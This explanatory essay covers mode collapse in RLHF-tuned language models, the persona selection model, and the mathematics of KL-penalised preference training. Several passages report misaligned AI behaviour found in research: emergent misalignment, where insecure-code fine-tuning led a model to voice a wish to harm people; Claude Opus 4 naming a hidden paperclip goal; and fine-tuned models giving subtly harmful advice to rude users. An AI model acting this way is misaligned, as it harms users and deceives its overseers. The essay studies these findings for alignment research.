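# Mode collapse in RLHF-tuned models and what preference feedback reveals about a base model's values

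## Base models, simulated characters and the question about their values

A large language model is a neural network that reads a text and gives a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. To write, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Developers make chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude by putting a plain text predictor through several more rounds of training, and both the predictor and the assistant generate text this way. The predictor can continue a text in the voice of almost anyone. After the further training, one voice usually dominates, with fairly steady opinions about politics, morals and itself, and it is not obvious where those opinions come from.

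### From text prediction to an assistant

The first stage is pretraining. Developers run the network over a very large body of text (web pages, books, code, forum threads) and adjust its parameters so that it gives more probability to whichever token actually came next. The result is a base model. Pretraining rewards likely text, whether or not the text is helpful or true, so a base model that receives a question continues whatever document the question seems to belong to. Take the prompt "Is it ever right for a country to go to war?" Four runs of a base model might continue it as follows (the continuations are invented):

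- "No. I buried two sons, and no flag was worth either of them."
- "I commanded a brigade for six years. Ask the people we got out."
- "Discuss with reference to at least two thinkers. (25 marks)"
- "here we go again, can a mod lock this"

An assistant made from the same base model gives roughly the same answer every time. The answer is a paragraph that mentions self-defence, sets out the pacifist case and offers more detail.

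Prompting alone can make a base model act partly like a helpful assistant. If the text looks like a dialogue between a user and a capable "Assistant", helpful replies become the likely continuation. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) mentions an early prompt that used fourteen sample conversations for this purpose. But the results depend on how the prompt is framed. *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation selections from the work* reports that GPT-3 sorted lists of numbers better when the prompt resembled the output of a Python program than when it asked for a sorted list, perhaps because a plain request led the model to imitate a person who sorts badly. Developers therefore also change the network itself, and everything they do to it after pretraining is called post-training.

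Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers train the model to imitate good replies in example conversations, again by raising the probability of each next token. In preference training, which comes next, the model writes two answers to a prompt and a rater, either a person or another AI model, picks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use many of these choices to train a second network, the reward model, to score answers by predicting what raters would prefer. They then adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model, normally the model after SFT. Direct methods, the best known being direct preference optimisation (DPO), skip the reward model and adjust the language model from the comparisons themselves. Many developers also use reinforcement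 learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and code.

At some point in this sequence, developers may also try to give the assistant a personality. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, calls this character training and says little public research had explored it by mid-2026. Outside researchers therefore know little about how deliberately a developer chose its commercial assistant's opinions.

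### Characters and the network that writes them

In the example, the same network wrote both the grieving parent and the brigade commander, who disagree about war. The pseudonymous writer janus built a general account on cases like this in the September 2022 essay "Simulators". Astral Codex Ten's *Janus Simulators* says that earlier writers on AI safety had sorted imagined systems into types, such as the oracle, which answers questions, and had argued about which type was safest. Janus held that the GPT models belonged to none of these types.

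janus describes a base model as a simulator, a general rule for continuing text. On this account, the parent and the commander are characters it simulates when the text calls for them. The laws of physics govern a scheming politician without sharing the politician's ambitions. A rule for continuing text will likewise continue a villain's plan or a hero's, or end the scene and drop both. Pretraining rewards accurate prediction of the commander's next sentence, whether or not the commander is right. So the fact that a character has aims does not show that the network has them.

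Simulated characters are also called personas, a word that people use loosely. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) defines a persona as the hidden characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across all the documents from one speaker. Someone who writes stiffly at work and casually to friends still has one persona if both kinds of writing reflect the same values. This definition also suggests why a text predictor would learn personas, since a good guess about who is speaking makes the next words easier to predict.

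### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues, who credit janus among several earlier writers, extend this picture to post-training. They argue that post-training refines one of the simulator's characters, the Assistant, rather than replacing the simulator with a different kind of machine. A person who chats with an AI assistant is, in their view, mostly dealing with that character.

*The persona selection model* formally describes training as updating on evidence. Pretraining gives the network a distribution over characters, and so a set of hypotheses about what the Assistant is like. Each training example pairs an input with an output, and hypotheses under which the Assistant would have produced that output gain weight while the others lose it. The result is still a distribution, so the current conversation can still change the Assistant's character.

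A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates the mechanism. Suppose the training example is code with a security hole that nobody asked for. The new weight of each hypothesis is its old weight times the chance that the character it describes would write that code, rescaled so that the weights sum to one.

| The Assistant is | Weight before | Chance of writing the code | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
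| competent and honest | 90% | 0.1% | 9% |
| careless | 9% | 5% | 43% |
| malicious | 1% | 50% | 48% |

Emergent misalignment is the finding that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code in answer to simple requests also begins to express a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues argue that the code is evidence of its author's character, and that the model then shows this character in unrelated conversations. When the user's prompt explicitly asks for insecure code, the code no longer suggests malice, and the broad misbehaviour does not appear. In another experiment they report, a model trained on archaic bird names answered other questions as if it were still the nineteenth century, even saying that the United States had 38 states.

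One can object that the account would fit any result. Careless programmers write plenty of insecure code, so if the model had merely become sloppy, that too would have looked like a sensible inference about character. The arithmetic partly supports this objection. If careless programmers write such code 30% of the time instead of 5%, one example raises the probability of malice only from 1% to 15%. That is still an increase, as the account predicts, but its size depends on numbers that nobody has measured. The objection is weaker for the bird names, since few modern people use them.

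There is also evidence from inside the networks. Marks and colleagues cite work on GPT-4o in which researchers found an internal feature whose strength largely controlled emergent misalignment. The same feature responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. They also cite a study that found an "Assistant Axis", a direction in the network's internal activity that tracks how assistant-like the current speaker is. This direction is already present in the base versions of the same models. Marks and colleagues caution that features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret, which would make the evidence for their account look stronger than it is.

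The researchers' most telling example of where values come from involves Claude Opus 4. They started the model's private reasoning with a half-finished sentence about not revealing its secret goal, and the model completed it with making paperclips. That goal is very common in stories about AI catastrophe, and the researchers find it very implausible that any part of Claude's post-training encouraged it.

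The later experiments in *Story Imprinting* (2026) fit the account less well. Researchers fine-tuned models on short stories about human characters, including some in which a helpful adviser starts to give subtly harmful advice after an insult. With 100 such stories among 6,000, GPT-4.1 afterwards gave harmful advice in 16% of test conversations in which the user turned rude, and in none in which the user stayed polite. The paper's abstract mentions a possible conflict with the persona selection model. The conflict seems to be that an assistant who writes a story about a saboteur at a user's request gives hardly any evidence of being one, so the evidence about the Assistant's own conduct should have changed little. However, traits passed more readily from characters who resembled the Assistant. When a system prompt made the model dismissive, it picked up more from the dismissive characters.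 The training still appears to have generalised by character, even if the updating works differently from how Marks and colleagues describe it.

Marks and colleagues leave open how much of an assistant's behaviour the character explains, and describe a range of views. At one end, the network has alien aims of its own and merely plays the Assistant, a view often drawn as a monster (a "shoggoth") behind a smiling mask. At the other end, the network has no aims and is like an operating system on which the Assistant runs. An intermediate view includes what they call a router, a simple learned mechanism that selects which character speaks. For example, if developers trained for the time users spend chatting, the network might learn to switch characters until one held the user's attention. The whole system would then pursue engagement although none of its characters cared about it. Anthropic's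 *The persona selection model*, a shorter notice for general readers, expresses confidence that the account captures an important part of how assistants behave now, but much less confidence that it is complete or will still hold after longer and more intensive post-training.

### Three things "the base model holds V" could mean

If the network and its characters are different things, the claim that a base model "holds" some value V is ambiguous. People mean at least three things by it, and one can be true of a base model when the others are not.

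V may be a *default*, meaning that when a prompt calls for an assistant, the character the base model is most likely to produce holds V. V may be a *share*, meaning that a certain proportion of the characters the base model can produce, weighted by how often they appear, hold V. Or V may be a *constant*, meaning that it appears whichever character is speaking.

The pacifist and the general can serve as a test. Let V be the rejection of all war, and suppose for simplicity that the model can simulate only three characters (the numbers are again invented).

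| Character | Chance of rejecting all war | Share of speakers in ordinary text | Share when the prompt calls for an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacifist | 95% | 30% | 5% |
| General | 5% | 30% | 5% |
| Cautious adviser | 10% | 40% | 90% |

Write $p(c \mid x)$ for the probability that character $c$ continues text $x$, and $v(c)$ for the chance that this character expresses V. The probability of seeing V is then

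$$P(V \mid x) = \sum_c p(c \mid x)\, v(c).$$

Pacifism's share is 34% over ordinary text and 14% under the assistant prompt. It is not the default under that prompt, because the most likely assistant is the adviser, who rejects all war one time in ten. It also varies by character, since the general almost never voices it.

The example also shows that each claim depends on things outside the network. If the prompt described an assistant run by a Quaker charity, the pacifist might become the most likely speaker, which would change the default without changing any parameters. The share depends on which texts one averages over, and a sample of military memoirs would give a different figure from a sample of sermons. Claims about a base model's default should therefore specify the prompt, and claims about its share should specify the mix of texts.

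A constant is the only one of the three that seems like a value of the network itself, and it is the hardest to establish. The pacifist and the general might both treat civilian deaths as a loss that needs justifying, but this is weak evidence because most people would say the same, and so would a good predictor of human text. A serious test needs characters for whom V is out of place, such as a warlord in a novel who has shown no such scruple so far. If he too begins to regret the deaths, something other than faithful prediction is affecting the output. A base model has little reason to develop constants of this kind, since its training texts include many such characters and giving them unwarranted scruples would make its predictions less accurate.

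Marks and colleagues report an experiment that comes close to such a test. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user proposes two tasks and flips a coin to choose between them, and they cut the message off just before the result. One task was a harmless dice problem of a kind the assistant prefers. The other was a script for poisoning a city's water. The model had to continue the *user's* words, and it completed the message with the side of the coin that led to the dice problem 88% of the time and the other side 1% of the time. The bias persisted across 50 variants that swapped tasks and sides. The base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically gave each side about 50%.

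After post-training, then, the assistant's preference also appeared in text written in someone else's voice, where the base model showed no sign of it. The setting was still a chat with an assistant, which limits how far the result generalizes to "whatever character is speaking." The paper includes several possible explanations. The network may have taken on the Assistant's preferences, it may have learned to predict worlds in which things go the Assistant's way, or the Assistant's traits may leak into every character. The main point for a base model's values is that post-training can turn a default into something closer to a constant, so finding a constant in a finished assistant doesn't show that the base model had it.

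The three meanings also affect what preference labels could reveal. A rater's choice carries information about V only when the two answers differ on V. If V is a constant, both answers contain it, so the label gives no information about it. If V appears in a middling share of answers, many pairs will differ on it, and the raters can push the model toward or away from V.

### Mode collapse at three levels

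Mode collapse occurs when a model concentrates its probability on a few answers, themes or characters, where it earlier spread it over many. *Generative AI mode collapse* describes it as a side effect of RLHF and similar training, and gives three examples: models that cannot produce random numbers, models that lapse into rhyme when a user asks for unrhymed verse, and models that no longer imitate a varied population well enough for social science. These examples show collapse in the next word, the whole answer and the character, respectively.

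A model's output can collapse at one level and stay varied at another. For example, a model might write a convincing pacifist and a convincing general who both choose 42 when asked for a number between 1 and 100. Its next-word probabilities have collapsed at that point in the text, but its characters remain distinct. Another model might have forty ways of phrasing the opening of a joke but always tell the same joke. Measuring variety in only the first few words would miss this collapse, which a reader of the whole answers would notice.

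Average uncertainty per token can also make a model look severely collapsed when its answers are varied. Suppose a model writes answers of 100 tokens, chooses the first token evenly among 1,000 possibilities, and then has only one way to continue. The first choice carries about 10 bits of uncertainty and the other 99 carry none, so the average is about a tenth of a bit per token, even though the model can produce 1,000 different answers.

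Of the levels of collapse, collapse of character is closest to values, and it can occur even when a model's answers vary. An assistant may write a thousand poems about war that share no lines but all have the same gentle, regretful voice. Conversely, a model may still play a general on request but give the same speech every time.

When a character stops appearing unprompted after RLHF, the model may have lost it or may still be able to produce it. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) takes the persona selection model to imply the second possibility, in which RLHF makes the assistant more likely to appear but leaves the other personas available. Some evidence is consistent with this. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it wrote no poem and continued the text as though it came from inside a data file, much as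 a base model might. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026), a classifier that saw only the posts of AI agents with assigned personas identified the right one of 43 personas 32.6% of the time, against 2.3% by chance. The classifier result is limited evidence, though, because a persona could be recognisable from mentions of its job and hometown and still have the assistant's opinions.

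### Where a surviving value could come from

Suppose developers train a model on preferences and the finished assistant reliably expresses a value V. Can we infer something from this about the base model, about the people who gave the feedback, or about neither? We can look for evidence in four places.

1. *Pretraining.* The base model may already have given V to the character it produces in the assistant's role. Minder and colleagues changed only what their models read during pretraining, gave them all the same supervised fine-tuning, and found different orderings of values at the end. A leaning in a base model can itself have a mixed ancestry, because today's web text contains a great deal of output from earlier assistants. *Generative AI mode collapse* points out that models without any RLHF of their own end up imitating ChatGPT.

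2. *SFT examples.* The replies that the model learned to imitate may express V, or may lead to it by a less direct route. One experiment in *Story Imprinting* used stories in which characters argue for helping future generations or for helping people alive now. In the comparison condition the researchers assigned the characters' universities at random, so that prestige favoured neither view. GPT-4.1's preference for a future-focused charity over a present-focused one still rose from 16.3% to 69.2% on forced choices, although its free-form answers barely moved, from 25.2% to 27.5%.

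3. *Preference labels.* Raters may have favoured answers that express V. *Are we aligning the model or just its mask* regards every such choice as an implicit vote on which character should take the assistant's part, so raters who only meant to reward a clear or polite answer may have voted for the opinions of whoever tends to write that way.

4. *Side effects of the training algorithm.* V may grow although neither the examples nor the labels favour it. An update rule might strengthen whichever answer was already the commonest. Or the optimisation might exploit an error in the reward model and arrive at behaviour that no rater endorsed, a risk that *Are we aligning the model or just its mask* considers smaller for DPO, which has no separate reward model to exploit.

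An assistant that declines to endorse any war could have come to do so in any of four ways, and its words would be the same in each case. The assistant character that the base model was most likely to simulate may have been a pacifist from the start. The people who wrote the sample replies may have avoided the subject of justified force, or raters may have marked down answers that sounded warlike. Or the refusal may have been only slightly more likely than the model's other answers until training made it much more likely.

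The sources also interact. Raters compare answers that the model wrote, usually after SFT, so a preference label is always a choice among options shaped by earlier training. Raters will seldom see a view that pretraining and SFT have made very rare, even if they would have preferred it. The penalty for moving away from the reference model also helps keep such views rare.

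## What preference training does to a base model's probabilities

During RLHF, the reward model's scores shift probability toward answers that raters would prefer, while a penalty for diverging from the reference model limits how far the probabilities move. This trade-off has an exact solution, which gives the probability of every answer in a perfectly trained model. The solution therefore shows which simulated characters remain and how often each one appears.

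### The penalised objective and its solution

Fix a prompt and let $y$ stand for a possible answer. Write $r(y)$ for its reward, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ for its probability under the reference model and $\pi(y)$ for its probability under the model in training. RLHF looks for the $\pi$ that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

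The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the new model puts more probability on answers that the reference model rarely gives. The weight β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence.

Without the KL penalty, the ideal model always gives the top-scoring answer. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They stress that a better reward model would not prevent it, because even a reward that captured human preferences perfectly would still have a highest-scoring answer.

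With the penalty, a little algebra gives the answer. Both sums are averages over $\pi$, so they combine into one:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one. Let $Z$ be its sum over all answers, and divide by it to get

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

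The objective then becomes $\beta \log Z$ minus β times the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$. Training cannot change $Z$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best possible model is $\pi^*$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof along these lines. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives DPO from the same formula, so DPO has the same ideal end point as RLHF.

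In words, each answer keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and then everything is rescaled. Suppose the reference model answers a question about war as one of three characters, each with a single answer. The raters slightly prefer the pacifist to the adviser and clearly prefer the general, perhaps because he gets to the point. (All the numbers are invented.)

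| Character | Reference probability | Reward | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious adviser | 60% | 0 | 55% | 4% |
| Pacifist | 30% | 0.1 | 30% | 5% |
| General | 10% | 0.5 | 15% | 91% |

At β = 0.1, the general's weight is 0.1 × $e^{5}$ ≈ 14.8. The adviser's is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and the pacifist's is 0.3 × $e^{1}$ ≈ 0.8, so the general's probability is 14.8/16.3, or about 91%. The last two columns assume the same rater tastes and differ only in β, which determines whether the model mostly keeps its old default or abandons it. The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, since multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten.

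If two characters earn the same reward, the formula multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change, even if one starts out a thousand times rarer than the other. If the raters give the pacifist and the general 0.5 each and the adviser nothing, then at β = 0.1 the adviser falls to 1%, while the pacifist rises to 74% and the general to 25%. The pacifist is still three times as common as the general, although the raters like them equally. A lower β would bring the adviser's probability even closer to zero without changing that three-to-one ratio.

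### The reward as evidence

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ as the likelihood, and the ideal trained model as the posterior. The arithmetic is the same as in the insecure-code table of the previous section, but the evidence here is an assumption that the model does well by the reward's standard, rather than an observation of a character writing some text. The developer sets how strongly this assumption counts by choosing β.

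Since $e^{r/0.1}$ is $e^{r}$ raised to the tenth power, lowering β from 1 to 0.1 treats one piece of evidence as ten independent pieces that all agree. The model becomes more certain of the high-reward responses even though it has no new evidence for them.

If a character can give many answers, its new weight is its old weight times the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the answers it would have given. At low β, this average depends mostly on the character's best answers. For example, a steady character might always get a reward of 0.3, while an erratic one gets 0.5 a tenth of the time and otherwise zero. At β = 0.05, the erratic character's weight is multiplied by a factor more than five times as large as the steady one's, though its average reward is a sixth as large. Preference training can therefore increase the weight of a character whose answers raters would usually have scored low.

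The Bayesian reading also distinguishes between defining a bad target and failing to reach a good one. Korbak and colleagues thought the penalised target was a good one. They credit the KL penalty with preserving the original model's fluency and diversity, and the β = 1 column is consistent with this, since all three characters remain.

### When the target itself has collapsed

The β = 0.1 column looks rather different, and real settings are often more extreme. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, ask whether the ideal solution is diverse at all, given unlimited computing power and perfect optimisation. They count a solution as diverse if every high-reward answer has a high probability. Their main tool is the ratio between two answers, in which $Z$ cancels:

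$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

This equation can produce collapse in two ways. If two answers start out equally probable and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, the better answer ends up more than $10^{43}$ times as probable. If the rewards are equal, as when a program gives every correct solution one point, the ratio of the answers' probabilities stays the same at any β, so a correct but unusual solution remains less probable than a common one.

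Setting the two probabilities equal also gives the β at which a model's most likely output changes. In the three-character example, the general becomes more likely than the adviser once β drops below 0.5 / log 6, or about 0.28. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this kind of prediction in a small simulation with two high-reward regions. The formula predicted a switch at β = 0.132, and the more likely region in the trained distribution did change between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

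*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to reach the opposite conclusion, that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because the ideal solution gives every answer some probability if the reference model does. The two papers agree on the mathematics but define mode collapse differently. An answer with a probability of $10^{-43}$ is still possible, but no user will ever see it, so the stricter standard of GX-Chen and colleagues is the useful one for studying which characters speak. The word "designed" in the title of their published version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), is a little strong, since a large enough β avoids the first route. The paper itself says that common settings "tend to" specify targets concentrated on one high-reward region.

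GX-Chen and colleagues show that reversing the direction of the penalty, so that it measures how far the reference model is from the new one, leads to a different family of solutions but doesn't guarantee diversity. This "forward" KL is a familiar suggestion and is usually expected to spread probability widely. In the three-character example at β = 0.1, it would give the adviser about 12%, the pacifist 7% and the general 81%. When rewards are equal, the old ratios still don't change.

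Their own remedy changes the reward. The developer sets a threshold τ above which an answer counts as good. Among the good answers, one picks an anchor $z$, usually the answer that the reference model finds most likely, and replaces the reward of every other good answer by

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta \left( \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \right).$$

The bonus exactly offsets the answer's low starting probability. In the equal-reward example, the pacifist is the anchor and the general's reward rises from 0.5 to 0.61, so both characters end up each with a probability of just under 50%. GX-Chen and colleagues call the method Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), and it takes only a few extra lines of code.

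The first test of MARA was a toy task in which Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, had to produce a random integer, either 1 or 2. Any correctly formatted 1 or 2 earned full reward. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs settled on a single answer, while many of the MARA runs produced both numbers about equally often. The results for open-ended chat were weaker. Starting from Qwen3-1.7B, MARA raised the number of meaningfully different answers from 4.0 to 4.1 with one form of the penalty and to 4.6 with the other, with standard errors of about 0.25. It also improved scores from a separate reward model, but a measure of how widely the answers' meanings varied fell from 0.22 to about 0.19, much as it did with ordinary training.

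MARA also builds in a value judgment, since any two characters who pass the threshold speak equally often, even if the raters clearly preferred one of them. Among good answers, it removes the prior's influence and some of the raters' influence.

### From a majority to near-unanimity

So far the rewards have come from nowhere. In RLHF they come from comparisons between pairs of answers, usually through the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the share of raters who prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

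$$p = \frac{e^{r(y_1)}}{e^{r(y_1)} + e^{r(y_2)}}.$$

Solving for the reward gap gives the log of the odds, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$. Suppose 60% of raters prefer an answer that calls some wars just and 40% prefer one that rejects all war. The gap is then log 1.5, or about 0.41. If the reference model gives each answer half the time and β is 0.1, the tuned model's odds are $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, so it gives the majority's answer about 98% of the time.

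That figure matches neither the reference model's even split nor the raters' nearly even one. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove that with two possible answers, the ideal probability of answer $y$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, p^{1/\beta}$, where $p$ is the share of raters who prefer $y$. They report typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises the raters' shares to between the 10th and the 100th power. In their example, an 80/20 split at β = 0.1 becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001%. At β = 0.01, even a 51/49 split would give the majority answer about 98%.

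The prior can soften or reverse this effect. If the reference model gave the just-war answer only 10% of the time, training on the same 60/40 split among raters would raise that to about 87%. If it gave the answer 1% of the time, training would raise that to 37%, and the model would still usually give the answer that the minority of raters preferred. Someone who saw only the finished model would then wrongly conclude that most raters preferred that answer.

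Slocum and colleagues trace the problem to β, which weights both terms of the KL divergence in standard training. The cross-entropy term penalises answers that are unlikely under the reference model, and the entropy term rewards variety in the new model's answers. Their alternative, Soft Preference Learning, keeps β as the weight on cross-entropy and gives entropy a separate weight, α. The ideal solution is then proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\, p^{1/\alpha}$. At α = 1, if raters split 60/40 between two answers that are equally likely under the reference model, the new model also splits 60/40.

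In practice, they found that the best settings lay between standard training and full proportionality. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on a public preference dataset and measured the trade-off between variety and quality in nine ways. The usual remedy for repetitive output is to raise the sampling temperature, which flattens the probabilities of each next token. Their method beat DPO with this remedy on all nine measures. With 128 attempts per problem, it also solved 10% more hard grade-school mathematics problems than standard DPO. Standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems, where the most likely approach usually works and variety is a disadvantage.

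Whether it is a fault to exaggerate the majority's preference depends on why the raters disagree. People who disagree about war hold different views, and a model that turns a 60/40 split into 98/2 misrepresents them. But if all the raters share one standard and 40% of them misread the answers, exaggerating the majority corrects their mistakes, as a majority vote would. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge this. Raters disagreed in 37% of cases in the dataset they used, and they cite work that attributes much of the disagreement to random noise. A label looks the same whether it reflects an opinion or a mistake, so an algorithm trained only on labels cannot treat the two differently.

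### Matching the raters

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, set a stricter goal, that the model's probabilities equal the preference shares in the reward model. Each answer $y$ should then have probability $e^{r(y)}$ divided by the sum of $e^{r}$ over all answers. They prove that standard RLHF misses this target even if the reward model represents human preferences exactly. Their analysis includes one exception, when β = 1 and the reference model gives every possible answer the same probability, which no language model does. They call the distortion preference collapse when it is so strong that minority preferences virtually vanish.

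This claim is stronger than the common complaint that one reward model cannot represent a diverse public. Better data and a better reward model would not remove the distortion, because it arises in the last step, when the algorithm trains the language model against the reward.

Xiao and colleagues look for a penalty whose optimum is the matching distribution. They write down the condition for a maximum, require the matching distribution to satisfy it, and solve the resulting differential equation. Apart from terms that do not affect the optimum, the only solution is to replace the KL penalty with a bonus of $-\log \pi(y)$ for each answer. The average of this bonus is the entropy of the model's answers. The algebra from the start of this section then applies with β = 1 and no reference model. In the three-character example, the result is 27% for the adviser, 29% for the pacifist and 44% for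 the general, whatever the prior was.

This would be ideal for anyone who wanted to read the raters' preferences from a finished model, but it failed badly when Xiao and colleagues first applied it to text. They measured perplexity, which is low when text reads naturally, and found that the small model OPT-1.3B scored about 7 after standard RLHF and 2,344 after the new method. The likely reason is that most strings of tokens are nonsense, which reward models aren't trained to score. In standard RLHF, the reference model keeps the nonsense out.

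They therefore tried a conditional version, which matches preferences only among meaningful answers and heavily penalises the rest. It reduced the divergence between the language model's and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B (29%) and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B (41%). This metric measures agreement with the reward model, which the method is designed to increase, so the results do not show that the models agree better with people. The failure of the first version may be more informative. The reference model's probabilities reflect both its grammar and its opinions, so a KL penalty that preserves the grammar also preserves the opinions.

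### Why the finished model cannot identify its sources

At β = 0.1, each row of this table leads to the model discussed earlier, which says 98% of the time that some wars are just.

| Reference model gives the just-war answer | Raters who prefer it | Finished model gives it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 98.3% |
| 98.3% | 50% | 98.3% |
| 99.97% | 40% | 98.3% |

In the first row, the raters' preferences determined the result. In the second, the raters were indifferent and the model's probabilities stayed the same. In the third, most raters opposed the answer and training slightly reduced its probability.

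The same freedom exists for any finished model and any number of answers. Choose whatever prior you like, provided that it gives every answer some probability, and define the reward as

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

Substituting this reward into the closed-form solution turns the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ into $\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, so the prior cancels and the result is exactly the finished model. Every such prior is therefore consistent with every finished model under some reward. Asking the finished model more questions or measuring its answers more carefully will not show which prior it came from, because even knowing all its probabilities exactly would not be enough.

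Outside information about the raters can narrow the range. If we knew that they split no more unevenly than 60/40 on this question, in either direction, the first and last rows would be the limits, and the prior would lie between 50% and 99.97%. This interval is still wide, and calculating it requires knowing β.

Access to the reference model helps far more. With both its probabilities and the finished model's, one can compute the log ratio above, which Rafailov and colleagues call the implicit reward. For the three characters at β = 0.1, it is −0.28 for the adviser, −0.18 for the pacifist and 0.22 for the general. These differ from the original rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.5, but the gaps between them are the same. The formula recovers rewards only up to a constant for each prompt, $\beta \log Z$, so one cannot tell whether the raters found all three answers excellent or all three terrible. Rafailov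 and colleagues prove that this constant affects neither the preferences predicted from the rewards nor the ideal model.

The log ratio still mixes several things together:

- The general may have gained because raters agreed with him about war, or because they liked short sentences.
- Raters may favour text that sounds familiar, and then some of the prior's own leaning comes back as reward.
- The reward model may score an answer higher than any rater would, and the log ratio does not separate its errors from the raters' views.
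- Because the reference model comes after SFT, anything that SFT taught counts as "prior" in this calculation, even if the base model showed no sign of it.

The last problem can be partly solved if the developer has also kept the base model, because one can then measure the change from base to SFT and the change from SFT to the finished model separately. The other three problems need experiments that vary the raters, the reward model or the style of the answers.

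### How real training departs from the formula

According to Xiao and colleagues, the closed form assumes that the network can represent any set of probabilities and that training finds the best one. A real network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training it on prompts about war may also change its answers about chess.

Finite sampling matters most for rare characters, and it makes real training even less favorable to them than the formula predicts. Under the formula, a high enough reward can make any character common, but in practice RLHF scores only answers that the model has written. Suppose a character speaks once in 100,000 answers, and its answers would earn 2 points more than anyone else's. At β = 0.1, the formula makes it almost the only speaker. But a run that samples 10,000 answers has about a one-in-ten chance of sampling that character at all, and if it never appears,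 no reward can reinforce it.

The way in which training moves probability can also distort the result. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse gradient ascent on average reward in an idealised model that chooses directly among outcomes. Write $p_i$ for the probability of outcome $i$ and $a_i$ for its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average. They find that

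$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j.$$

Each outcome's probability multiplies its update, so common outcomes grow faster than rare ones with the same reward. In an example without a KL penalty, the pacifist starts at 30%, the general at 10% and the adviser at 60%, and the first two get a reward of 1 while the adviser gets 0. Solving the equation shows that when the adviser has fallen to 1%, the pacifist is at 95% and the general at 4%. The ratio of pacifist to general has risen from 3:1 to 24:1, although the raters liked the two equally. As the adviser disappears, the advantages shrink and the drift slows, so the last part of the collapse takes a very long time.

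A KL penalty adds a term to the equation that pulls the ratio back toward 3 to 1, and Sinha and colleagues accept that it opposes the collapse. When β is small the pull is weak, and a run may well end before it has much effect. This may explain the experiment with the integers 1 and 2 better than the closed form does. Both answers earned the same reward, so the closed form would have kept their original ratio. Yet nearly every ordinary run lost one of them, and most settled on 1, which the starting model already favoured. The closed form alone can't explain this unless the starting model was extremely lopsided.

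Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each outcome's reward by its frequency in the current batch, which cancels the multiplier. They tested this in a two-dimensional grid world with several equally good places to stop. The corrected algorithm found all of them, while the standard one converged on a single one. The corrected algorithm's distance from the intended distribution was also about a tenth as large. In four dimensions, the improvement was only about 30%.

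Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual algorithm for RLHF, clips its updates to keep each step small. This clipping can also distort the model's probabilities by favouring answers that were already common, even when the rewards are random.

Developers also stop training early. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference in practice compared with stopping once the model has moved a set distance from its starting point. The finished model is then somewhere on the path to $\pi^*$, or to the fully collapsed model if there was no penalty. Xiao and colleagues note that stopping early cannot remove the bias, since the path leads to a biased target. Early stopping also makes the log ratio harder to interpret. A model stopped partway has smaller log ratios than the formula predicts, so multiplying them by the official β would make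 the raters' preferences look weaker than they were. No single correction to β would fix this, because the probabilities of different answers change at different speeds.

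## The GPT-3 models and their favourite answers
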